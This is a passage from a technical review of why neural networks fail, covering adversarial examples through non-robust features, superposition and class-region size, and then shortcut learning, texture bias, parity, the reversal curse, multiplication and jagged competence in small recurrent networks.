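In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove such patterns from the training images. For each image, they built a substitute by adjusting an unrelated image until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the original. The substitutes should therefore contain mainly the features that a robust network uses. A classifier trained on them in the ordinary way was considerably robust, while one trained on substitutes built from an ordinary network was accurate but had almost no robustness. This suggests that fragility depends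 partly on the data and not only on the training method.

### Objections to the relabelling experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that visible cues had slipped into the relabelled images. With random target classes, the visible content starts out unrelated to the label, so adding even a faint visible cue for "cat" to images labelled "cat" creates a useful correlation. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. After training on the random-target set, it reached 23.5% on normal photographs, so some of the result on that set comes from robust cues. After training on the fixed-target set, it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance. Leaked robust cues therefore don't explain the 43.7% result, which makes it the stronger evidence of the two.

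Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the perturbations are not needed for this sort of learning. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and used it to label the training images. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 images that the first had labeled incorrectly. This training set contained no correct labels or altered images, yet the new network scored 49.7% on normal photographs. Wallace thinks the wrong labels carry information about the first network, and that the second network partly reconstructs the first from them.

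Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that this restates their own hypothesis. A half-trained network may label a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often appear against green. A second network then learns that green suggests a frog, which helps it recognize real frogs. Their relabelling result also held when the second network had a different architecture, so that network could not have been copying the first one's weights. The reply seems right insofar as only cues that predict real labels could help on the normal test.

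A new network learns nothing useful from some attacks. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) looked for changes that fool one network while ten others, trained the same way from different random starting weights, still give the right answer. These attacks fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained one only 0.8% of the time. For standard attacks the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with the new attacks, the resulting network scored 2.5% on normal photographs.

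Nakkiran's standard attacks also gave a weaker result than the original. Networks trained on the resulting images gave the correct answer for 23.7% of normal photographs and the answer suggested by the visible content for 40.4%. With a different limit on the attacks, the correct answer became the more common of the two, at 33.2% against 27.3%. How strongly networks prefer fragile cues evidently depends on how one makes the attack.

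Another of Nakkiran's examples uses data with no fragile pattern. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. Black is coded as $-1$ and white as $+1$, and a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A deep network was still robust after one pass through the data. Once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image. The fragility here came from fitting mislabelled examples. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and said they had never claimed that fragile features were the only cause.

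Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features are useful outside ordinary classifier training in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They built sets of images containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and trained several kinds of network on them, including some that learned without labels, for example by removing noise from images. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, networks trained with labels on the non-robust images kept 65% of their normal accuracy, while networks trained to remove noise kept 14%. With the robust images, the figures were 88% and 86%.

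Li, Wang and colleagues infer that non-robust features are shortcuts peculiar to one way of training. But they extracted those features from a network trained with labels, so networks trained for a different goal might be expected not to use them. A cue that predicts the label on new photographs still carries information about the label, even if it is useless for other tasks. Their other finding weakens the original argument more. Under a stronger set of attacks, ordinary training on the "robust" images gave only limited robustness, so removing fragile cues from the data may not remove most of the weakness.

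### How overlapping features interfere

Superposition offers a way for attacks to work even when every feature is sound. Suppose a layer with two dimensions has to represent three features. It can give each one a direction, spaced 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1=(1,0),\quad v_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad v_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

If the features are present with strengths $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the layer holds the point $h=a_1v_1+a_2v_2+a_3v_3$. The next layer reads feature 1 by projecting $h$ onto $v_1$:

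$$v_1\cdot h = a_1-\tfrac12a_2-\tfrac12a_3.$$

The last two terms are interference. When feature 1 is present alone at full strength, the three readings are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the network recovers the features exactly. If features rarely occur together, representing all three adds little error on average and is better than dropping one.

An attacker can make the three features occur together. Suppose the network detects a feature when its reading is above ½. If the attacker leaves feature 1 at full strength and raises the other two to 0.6, the readings become 0.4, −0.2 and −0.2, so the network detects nothing.

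These changes are large, but smaller ones are enough when there are more features. Suppose a thousand other features each overlap with feature 1 by about 0.1, as roughly happens when a network spreads a thousand features evenly over a hundred dimensions. Changing each by 0.005 in the harmful direction lowers the reading of feature 1 by 0.5. The total length of that change is about 0.16, while lowering feature 1 directly by the same amount would take a change of length 0.5.

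Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found this effect in small networks trained to compress a list of features into a layer with fewer dimensions and then rebuild the list. The rarer each feature was in the data, the more features the networks packed in. As superposition formed, the damage from an attack one tenth as long as a typical input more than tripled, closely tracking the number of features per dimension.

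Elhage and colleagues note that this weakness could remain even with unlimited training data, because superposition is the best way to represent rare features when the loss is averaged over examples. On this account, a better optimiser would not help. They are reluctant to guess how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there are other convincing explanations.

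Gorton and Lewis (2025) went further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, arguing that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They gave four lines of evidence. One is that superposition could explain six known facts about these examples, including why perturbations look like noise and why adversarial training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, though explaining facts that were already known is fairly weak support.

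In toy experiments, they also trained thirty small networks, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and varied how often the features appeared. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped when the features lay in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. The ordinary network they examined closely had about twice as much interference as its adversarially trained counterpart. Some of the trained networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

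The fourth line of evidence comes from ResNet18, a real image classifier. Nobody can count its features directly, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active features at a time. The more adversarial training a classifier had received, the more accurately the autoencoders rebuilt its activity. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other reason for it. Another plausible reason is that a classifier that has learned to ignore fragile patterns has less to represent, which would also make its activity easier to rebuild. The experiment varied robustness and measured a proxy for superposition, so it can't show that superposition makes ResNet18 fragile.

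### Testing interference in image classifiers

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) controlled superposition by narrowing one layer. In their artificial task, each input contains several pieces of evidence for each of $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. They could therefore recompute the correct class after any change to the input and count an attack only if the network's answer changed but the correct class did not.

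The network passes the input through $m$ dimensions. Let $W_e$ be the matrix that maps the input to this narrow layer, and let $w_c$ be the direction from which the network reads class $c$. To turn class $j$ into class $k$, the best change of a given length is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j).$$

Attacks found by gradient descent matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). In a linear network this is nearly guaranteed, since the formula is the gradient, so we learn little about superposition from the match. Removing superposition is a much better test. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network one dimension per class, it stored the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With $m$ fixed, adding classes steadily lowered robust accuracy.

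They then tested vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches together, and added a narrow layer just before the output. If interference shapes an attack, then making the network classify a truck as a car should also change the scores for other classes in a predictable way. They predicted these changes from the directions in the final layer, leaving out the original and target classes because the attack determines those scores by design. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

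The clearest result comes from a poor classifier, since the two-dimensional network was only 58.7% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. But the narrow layer isn't essential. Stevinson and colleagues also trained transformers without it. As they increased weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the network's activity shrank from 29 effective dimensions to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

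Attacks still succeeded on the transformers with ten dimensions for ten classes, where the correlations were low and interference in the final layer explained little of what the attacks did. The cause there was either superposition in earlier layers, which are harder to examine, or something other than superposition. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but they have not shown that it is necessary.

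### How much of image space a class takes up

Salvatore and colleagues set aside what the network stores and look at which images it accepts. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with confidence above 90%:

$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of values in an image. To sample from this set, they start with random noise and follow the gradient towards the class until the classifier's confidence in that class passes 90%.

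Strictly speaking, the set has all $D$ dimensions, because a tiny enough change in any direction keeps the confidence above the threshold. Salvatore and colleagues instead estimate how many dimensions the samples effectively spread over. One measure is the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along their $j$th main direction. It equals 1 if they vary in a single direction and $D$ if they vary equally in all of them. The figure of 3,060 dimensions for an ordinary network is its participation ratio, and for real photographs of one class the ratio is about 10. The figure of 20 for photographs comes from a second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, which gave at least 500 for the network. The gap is enormous either way.

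A simple model shows why this could make a network fragile. Replace the class with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the image space. Its expected squared distance from a random image is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac d6}-R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. The difference between two random pixel values has variance $\frac16$. In the $D-d$ directions where the ellipsoid has no extent, all of that difference remains, which gives the first term. The second is whatever distance is left in the other $d$ directions after subtracting the radius. In simulations, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids of few dimensions to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

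Even a squared distance of 50 is too far for the usual attack, because changing every value by 8/255, the standard limit for CIFAR-10, gives a squared distance of only about 3. A class region has to be wide as well as high-dimensional to come close to everything. By the same formula, an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions but a radius of 1 would still be at a squared distance of about 467.

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 networks with different degrees of robustness. Robust accuracy was higher in the networks whose class regions had fewer dimensions. The squared distance from random noise to the class regions fell from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional networks to nearly zero for the highest-dimensional. Distances from real photographs followed the same pattern. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, compared with 10 for real photographs. In a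 few of their lowest-dimensional classes, the samples started to look like horses, dogs and deer.

The correlation is clear, but the sampling method gives one reason to doubt that dimension is the cause. If a small change to random noise is enough to make a fragile network confidently classify it as a cat, then the sampled "cats" are still almost random noise, which varies in nearly every direction. High dimension and short distance are then partly the same observation. A test on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, fits this interpretation. CLIP's region for a meaningless string of letters had about as many dimensions as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

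Robustness can also rise a long way before dimension falls much. One of the 18 networks had 43% robust accuracy, yet the participation ratio of its frog class was still 3,016. Adversarial training might raise robustness and shrink the class regions through separate mechanisms, and Salvatore and colleagues didn't change the dimension directly to see whether robustness changed too. Their proposal that robustness requires low-dimensional class regions is a reasonable hypothesis, but only the ellipsoid model gives it causal support.

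### Why attacks transfer between networks

An attacker who can't inspect a network can often fool it by training a second network and reusing the images that fool that one. Any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for this.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. They made adversarial digits for a deep network and tested other models on them. When a linear classifier also got a digit wrong, it chose the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network, which is less linear, the figure was 54.3%.

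Ilyas and colleagues attribute the transfer of attacks between networks to fragile patterns in the shared data. They trained five architectures on the fixed-target images made with one network. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by that network's attacks. Nakkiran's specially made attacks fit the same trend, since they did not transfer and a new network learned nothing useful from them.

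Stevinson and colleagues changed the transfer rate by varying how features occurred together in their artificial data. When the features occurred independently, each training run arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred in pairs, the rate rose to 33%. A stronger pattern of co-occurrence forced nearly the same arrangement in every run, and 98% of attacks transferred. This is the most direct evidence of a mechanism for transfer, although it comes from a toy network. The explanation is compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues, because in both cases regularities in the data give separate networks the same weaknesses.

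A network's weaknesses depend on what it is trained to do, as well as on its training data. Li, Wang and colleagues found that attacks hardly transferred between networks trained on the same images by different methods, such as classification and noise removal. The size of class regions explains why attacks are easy to find, but does not by itself explain why a change that fools one network should fool another.

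### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations describe different parts of the same process. Near-linearity lets many small changes add up. A network might be sensitive to those particular changes because of fragile patterns in the data, interference between features, or both. Large class regions may simply be another way of describing that sensitivity.

The stronger versions of these explanations conflict. If interference is the main cause, a network that stored its features without overlap would be robust even on ordinary photographs. But if fragile patterns are the main cause, that network would still use them, because they help it predict the labels. Salvatore and colleagues argue that fragile patterns cannot explain why the class regions of robust networks shrink as a whole. That argument is weaker than it looks, since a network that didn't use thousands of fragile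 patterns would need larger and more organised changes to an image of noise before it confidently classified the image as a cat.

Separating the explanations would require changing one suspected cause at a time and then attacking the network with the strongest available methods.

| Change | If fragile patterns are the main cause | If interference is the main cause | If large class regions are the main cause |
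|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce overlap between features, same photographs | Still fragile | Robust | Robust only if the regions shrink |
| Remove fragile patterns from the photographs, same network | Robust | Still fragile | Robust only if the regions shrink |
| Shrink the class regions directly | Robust only if the network stops using the patterns | Robust only if overlap falls | Robust |

Researchers have tried the second change, which produced considerable robustness in the original tests but limited robustness under stronger attacks. We would expect this result if fragile patterns were one cause among several, though the method may also have left some of these patterns in the images. Researchers can't yet test the first change because nobody knows how to remove superposition from a full-sized image classifier without changing much else.

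Goodfellow and colleagues tried a crude version of the third in 2014. They trained a network to reject random noise, and it learned to do so perfectly, but a single gradient step on the noise fooled it again. A better test would be to train a network to reject noise altered by many such steps, without ever showing it an altered photograph, and then measure its robust accuracy on photographs.

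## Experiments on shortcuts and on skills that training misses

Shortcuts and capability gaps make neural networks fail even on inputs that no attacker has altered. Their causes are often easier to identify than those of adversarial examples, because researchers can build a task with a known correct rule, or change one part of the training while keeping the rest fixed.

### Simple cues crowd out complex ones

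The network that told stars from moons by location could have used shape instead. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) tested how strongly networks prefer one usable feature over another. Each input was a list of numbers, and any one of several numbers in the list was enough to determine the label. For one of these, a single threshold separated the two labels. For the others, the labels alternated across five bands, so a classifier needed four thresholds.

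After training, the researchers scrambled some of the cues by shuffling their values among the test examples. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Scrambling the simple cue reduced the AUC to 0.5, but scrambling all the complex cues left it at 1.0, so the networks weren't using the complex cues. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and increasing the number of complex cues made no difference.

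A second dataset, in which the simplest cue had five bands and the others had seven, helps identify the cause. The networks relied entirely on the five-band cue, which they had not used when a single threshold was available. So they could represent and learn that cue, and the first dataset contained enough information for them to learn it. The optimiser's bias towards simple functions, known as simplicity bias, explains why they didn't learn it there.

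The preference for simple cues can also lower ordinary test accuracy. Shah and colleagues found that it persisted even when the simple cue predicted the label less well than the complex ones. Minimising the average loss doesn't require this preference, since using a better cue would lower the loss on new examples. Shah and colleagues also found that adversarial training and averaging several networks can fail to correct the preference.

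These tasks are artificial, and what counts as a "simple" cue depends on how the experimenters built them. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proposed a more general definition, in which a network is biased towards simplicity if its output depends almost entirely on a few directions in the input space. They proved that very wide networks with one hidden layer mostly use a single direction when that is enough to separate the classes, even if other features would allow a much more robust classifier. They also found that networks trained on real photographs, including pictures of birds whose background usually matched the species, depended on only a few directions.

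*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a model can do worse on one group than another because that group is more complex for the model, even when the dataset is balanced and has no obvious shortcut. Counting the examples in each group would not reveal this gap.

### Equal test scores, different models

Simplicity bias pushes different training runs towards the same cue. When the data and the bias still leave several solutions open, which one a run learns can depend on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

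One of their illustrations comes from epidemiology. In a simple model of an epidemic, each case infects $\beta$ people a day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. The number of cases $I$ then grows early on according to

$$\frac{dI}{dt}\approx\left(\beta-\frac1D\right)I.$$

Early case counts determine only the difference in brackets. For example, $\beta=0.2$ with $D=10$ and $\beta=0.35$ with $D=4$ both give growth of about 10% a day. But the predicted peak is about 15% of the population infected at once for the first pair and about 5% for the second. Test data from the same early weeks can't distinguish the two pairs, however many cases they contain.

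D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in practical networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary test and about 2.4 points on pixelated versions of the photographs. Networks that grade eye disease from photographs of the retina likewise performed similarly on the usual test but varied much more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

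Since the copies had the same architecture, data and optimiser, none of these explains why one copy did worse than another. The data are still at fault because they don't determine which solution is right, and images from the missing camera would narrow the choice. A developer who stress-tests one copy and then retrains the network can't assume that the new copy has the same weaknesses.

### Hospital marks in chest X-rays

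The pneumonia detector that relied on hospital marks comes from a 2018 study by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, where the pneumonia rate was 34.2%, and the National Institutes of Health, where it was 1.2%. A network trained on the pooled X-rays had an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on scans from a third source, in Indiana.

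A network could identify the institution from the scan more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, without looking for pneumonia, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test.

The lower score in Indiana could have other causes, such as different patients or labelling. To isolate the effect of the hospital cue, Zech and colleagues built training sets with different gaps between the two institutions' pneumonia rates. Networks trained with a gap did better on new scans from the same pool, but no better on the outside scans. The shortcut therefore came from the data. Unlike in Shah's experiments, it was not an obvious failure of optimisation, because using the hospital cue lowers the average loss on the pool.

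### Texture, local shape and global shape

People can usually recognise a cat from its outline. In 2018, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* reported that networks use surface texture about as much as shape, and that the shape information they use is local. The networks respond to pieces of an edge and to how neighbouring pieces relate, but respond little to the overall shape the pieces form.

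A year later, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues tested images in which the two cues conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Of an ordinary ImageNet network's answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 22% matched the shape. They then trained the same architecture on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and 81% of such answers matched the shape. Since they changed only the training images, this is good evidence that the training data cause much of the preference for texture.

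The structure of a photograph may also make texture easy to learn. In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte describes texture as shape at a fine scale. Far more pixels show texture than show an object's boundary, and the first layers of a network detect small local patterns.

However, forcing a choice between two conflicting cues doesn't measure how much a network needs either of them. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) removed shape, texture or colour from images and measured the loss of accuracy. By this test, convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, and newer architectures and training methods reduced that reliance. Medical models relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. The paper's title contradicts that of Geirhos and colleagues, but its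 finding about local shape agrees with the 2018 work.

The largest comparison so far appeared in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) describes how Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested people and more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur with no outline, or filled the picture with many small copies of the object, which kept its internal details but destroyed the overall outline. Every network did worse than the human participants on the silhouettes, and none reproduced the human pattern of performance across all the conditions.

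This is strong evidence that the weakness is common, but comparing finished networks doesn't reveal its cause, because they differ in many ways. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) reports that the *iScience* paper treats the gap as structural, not something that more data or larger models would fix. According to Voss, the paper's leading hypothesis is that training on large image collections teaches networks to favour texture. If so, different images or a different training task might help even without a new architecture.

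A smaller study helps separate the preference for texture from poor recognition of shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) tested five leading networks on objects with conflicting shape and texture and no shading to indicate depth. Their answers matched the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, a slight preference for shape. People identified the shape in 87% of trials, but they were told which cue to use, whereas the networks were not. That can't explain the whole gap, because the networks' answers matched either the shape or the texture in only 61% of trials.

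Some networks do use the arrangement of an object's parts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested 86 models with pairs of images made from the same pieces in different arrangements. One arrangement might depict a wolf and the other an elephant, so local texture can't distinguish them. The highest scores came from transformers trained either without labels or with image captions. Their performance collapsed when they were prevented from combining information from distant parts of an image, and a network that could see only small patches scored at chance.

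Researchers still disagree about whether networks need a new architecture to learn global shape. In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper from the chip company BrainChip, Kayyam (2026) argues that convolutional networks without feedback connections will remain biased towards texture whatever data they receive. Transformers' success on the anagrams fits this claim, but those transformers also had different training tasks and data. The repainted photographs are evidence against the strongest version of the claim, since training on them greatly reduced an ordinary convolutional network's texture bias. They don't show that the network learned global shape, because local pieces of an outline might have been enough. A fairer test would train several architectures on the same images with the same objective and compare them on silhouettes and anagrams.

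### Parity and the missing gradient

In all these cases the network finds a rule that works on its training data. On some other tasks, a network trained by gradient descent learns almost nothing, even though its architecture can represent a perfect solution. The standard example is parity, where the input is a string of $n$ bits and the label depends on whether the number of ones in some hidden subset $S$ of the positions is odd or even. $S$ can include every position. The winning rule in Nim also consists of parities.

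Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah explained the difficulty in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). Let $y_S(x)$ be the correct label, $+1$ or $-1$, and let every string be equally likely. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is

$$\nabla L_S(\theta)=E\big[f_\theta(x)\nabla f_\theta(x)\big]-E\big[y_S(x)\nabla f_\theta(x)\big].$$

Here $\nabla f_\theta(x)$ is how the network's output changes with each weight. The first term is the same for every possible target, so only the second term contains information about $S$.

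Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. They behave like perpendicular directions, and $\nabla f_\theta$ has only a fixed total amount of correlation to divide among all $2^n$ of them. Averaging over the possible subsets gives

$$\frac1{2^n}\sum_S\Big\|E\big[y_S(x)\nabla f_\theta(x)\big]\Big\|^2
=\frac{E\|\nabla f_\theta(x)\|^2}{2^n}.$$

The variance of the gradient across the possible targets can't exceed this bound. For 30 bits there are about 1.07 billion targets, so the variance is at most about one billionth of the average squared size of $\nabla f_\theta$. The signal scales with the square root of the variance, so it is at most about 1/33,000 of the typical size of $\nabla f_\theta$. A random batch of $B$ examples adds noise of roughly $1/\sqrt B$ on the same scale, so it would take about a billion examples for the signal to stand out.

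Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on such tasks. Learning took longer as the strings got longer, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing in any reasonable time. The failure comes from learning by gradients, because a hidden layer of a few dozen ReLU neurons can compute the parity of 30 bits, and a few dozen examples are normally enough to identify the hidden subset. Each example gives a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and a computer can solve those equations almost instantly.

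The result is an average over possible subsets. An engineer who already knows the subset can choose starting weights that compute its parity, and a target involving only two or three bits is much easier to learn because there are far fewer candidates. Parity also becomes easier if most input bits are zero, because the subset then usually contains no ones or a single one, and individual bits start to predict the answer. Gradient descent can therefore learn parity in some settings, but the gradient provides almost no information about which bits matter when the inputs are uniformly random and the subset is large and unknown.

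### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave a different example of missing guidance by showing that a language model trained on a statement in one order often failed to learn it in the other. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent in 79% of tests, but named the celebrity when given the parent in only 33%. Real facts may appear more often in one order, so the researchers also trained models on invented ones, such as a description of a fictional composer. Models trained on a name followed by a description gave that name no higher probability than a random one when shown only the description.

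A very small model shows how this can happen. Suppose a table of weights $W_{a,b}$ contains the score for producing word $b$ after word $a$. Training on "$a$, then $b$" raises $W_{a,b}$ and lowers the other scores in row $a$. The score for producing $a$ after $b$, $W_{b,a}$, is in a different row, so its gradient is zero and this example leaves it unchanged, even though a table with the right entries could handle both directions.

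Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed the training of a slightly richer model and a one-layer transformer in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the "Reversal Curse" via Training Dynamics*, and found the same asymmetry in the effective weights. Larger networks share weights between words, so the analysis doesn't prove that the reverse direction must fail in them, but it predicts what Berglund and colleagues observed.

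The 2023 figures don't show what current models can do, but the explanation still applies to facts that appear in the training data in only one order. The original models could reverse a fact given in their prompt, so they had the necessary reasoning ability. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, improved performance by also training on text in reverse order. In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), Nie, Zhu and colleagues trained a model to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. It beat GPT-4o at completing poems backwards. Changing either the order of the data or the training task helped, which suggests that the original failure came from the combination of the two rather than from too little capacity.

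### Why multiplication fails

Written arithmetic lets researchers check every intermediate step. Number the digits of two factors from the right, starting at zero, as $a_i$ and $b_j$. Digit $k$ of their product is the last digit of a running sum $s_k$, and the rest of that sum is the carry:

$$s_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_ib_j+r_{k-1},\qquad r_k=\left\lfloor\frac{s_k}{10}\right\rfloor,\qquad r_{-1}=0.$$

With two four-digit factors, the digit at $k=3$ depends on all eight input digits. The model must compute four products, add them to a carry that depends on earlier products, and keep only the last digit of the sum. The digits at the two ends of the answer are easier because they depend mostly on a few input digits.

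In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues found that transformers of two to twelve layers, trained in the ordinary way, got fewer than 1% of products of four-digit numbers entirely right. The models learned the digits near the ends of the answer but made little progress on the middle ones. A two-layer transformer of the same kind reached 100% when the researchers first trained it on written intermediate steps and then gradually removed the steps until it had to answer directly.

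They then examined how the successful model worked. A linear probe, a simple readout fitted to a network's internal activity, could recover the running sums accurately. The model used attention, which lets a transformer draw on information from earlier positions, to compute and store products of pairs of digits. When it reached a later digit of the answer, it retrieved the products it needed. The ordinarily trained model had not formed these long-range connections.

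To test this diagnosis, Bai and colleagues went back to training without written steps and added a second loss that rewarded the model for making the running sum $s_k$ readable from its internal activity. The two-layer model now reached 99%, so its architecture had already been sufficient. The extra targets added no new information, since the input digits determine every running sum. Ordinary training had converged on a partial solution, and the extra signal helped gradient descent find the full one.

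Multiplication resembles parity in that each output digit depends on a sum modulo 10, which hides the contribution of any single product. The gradient is more informative than it is for parity, though, since the models do learn some digits. Wies, Levine and Shashua proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) that training that also supplies intermediate results lets a network learn parities that gradient methods can't learn efficiently from the final answer alone. Supplying these results requires someone to know which ones are useful, which is easy for multiplication but much harder for a skill that nobody has broken into steps.

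### When a network learns an intermediate step unevenly

In experiments with small recurrent networks, Tsiokos (2026) found that supplying an intermediate result doesn't always help (*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*). "Jagged competence" means low average error together with failures on particular inputs.

In the task, a network receives a sequence of boards. Each board has four records, each placing a weight in one of five slots. Only the total weight in the first slot matters for the prediction. A total of 12 or less makes the board "low", 24 or more makes it "high", and anything in between makes it "neutral". A high board switches a hidden mode on, a low board switches it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. The network must predict the probabilities that the next board will be low, neutral or high. These are (½, ¼, ¼) when the mode is off and (¼, ¼, ½) when it is on.

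Tsiokos used a linear probe to check what the networks, trained only on these predictions, had learned about the totals. The probe recovered the total in the first slot for 97–98% of boards, up from 26–37% before training. For the other four slots, its accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. When Tsiokos changed the task so that the answer could depend on any slot, the probe recovered all five totals 88–95% of the time. The two tasks differed in other ways, but the result suggests that networks keep an intermediate quantity readable mainly where the final answer requires it.

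The networks' average error was at most 0.0003 bits per prediction, measured as the information lost by using a network's probabilities instead of the correct ones. The same error was 0.0135 bits for a predictor that used only the current board. But on specially constructed sequences, the largest error was about 0.25 in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The correct probabilities for the two modes are exactly 0.25 apart, so in the worst cases a network was about as wrong as if it had given the correct probabilities for the wrong mode.

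In a later version of the experiment, Tsiokos checked all 24,435 possible boards, treating boards with the same five totals as one. The networks from three training runs misclassified 58, 328 and 87 boards. All but 40 of these errors involved first-slot totals within one unit of a cutoff, although only 930 boards fall in that range. These boards were not especially rare in training, since by the game's probabilities they make up roughly 17% of the next boards when the mode is off and 28% when it is on. Showing the networks more boards at the cutoffs did not reliably fix the errors either, so poor coverage explains at most part of them.

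Tsiokos then made several changes one at a time, with the same starting weights and stream of training data.

| Change | Misread boards without the change, in three runs | Misread boards with it |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the exact probabilities instead of one randomly drawn outcome | 58, 328, 87 | 2, 1, 149 |
| Feed the network's own estimate of the totals into its prediction | 331, 725, 637 | 117, 43, 39 |
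| Supply each exact total through a separate input for every possible value, instead of as a scaled number | 317, 121, 10 | 0, 0, 2 |

The first change points to noisy labels as a cause, although one run got worse. The second and third point to the architecture and the form of the input, since neither changed the information in the data. Networks that also learned to output the totals, but didn't use that output for their prediction, got 473 to 815 boards wrong, compared with 58 to 328 for networks trained on the prediction alone. The extra signal that fixed multiplication can therefore fail when the network doesn't use the intermediate result.

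Further training can also damage an intermediate step that a network already performs perfectly. Tsiokos started with a component that computed the total correctly for all 1,555 possible sequences of weights in a slot, then trained it on the prediction alone. After one update with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, it was correct on only 393, 5 and 518 sequences in the three runs. Plain stochastic gradient descent left 1,440, 89 and 1,495 correct. When Tsiokos blocked the gradient from the prediction, all 1,555 stayed correct through 200 updates. So the damage came from training on the prediction and occurred with both optimisers, though these runs don't show whether the direction or the size of the updates mattered more.

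The networks had only about 40,000 weights, and three runs per condition are too few to estimate how often each problem occurs. Tsiokos examined 42 sequences on which the networks failed. Of these failures, 20 coincided with a misread board, 3 coincided with an error in carrying the mode forward, and 19 had no identified cause.

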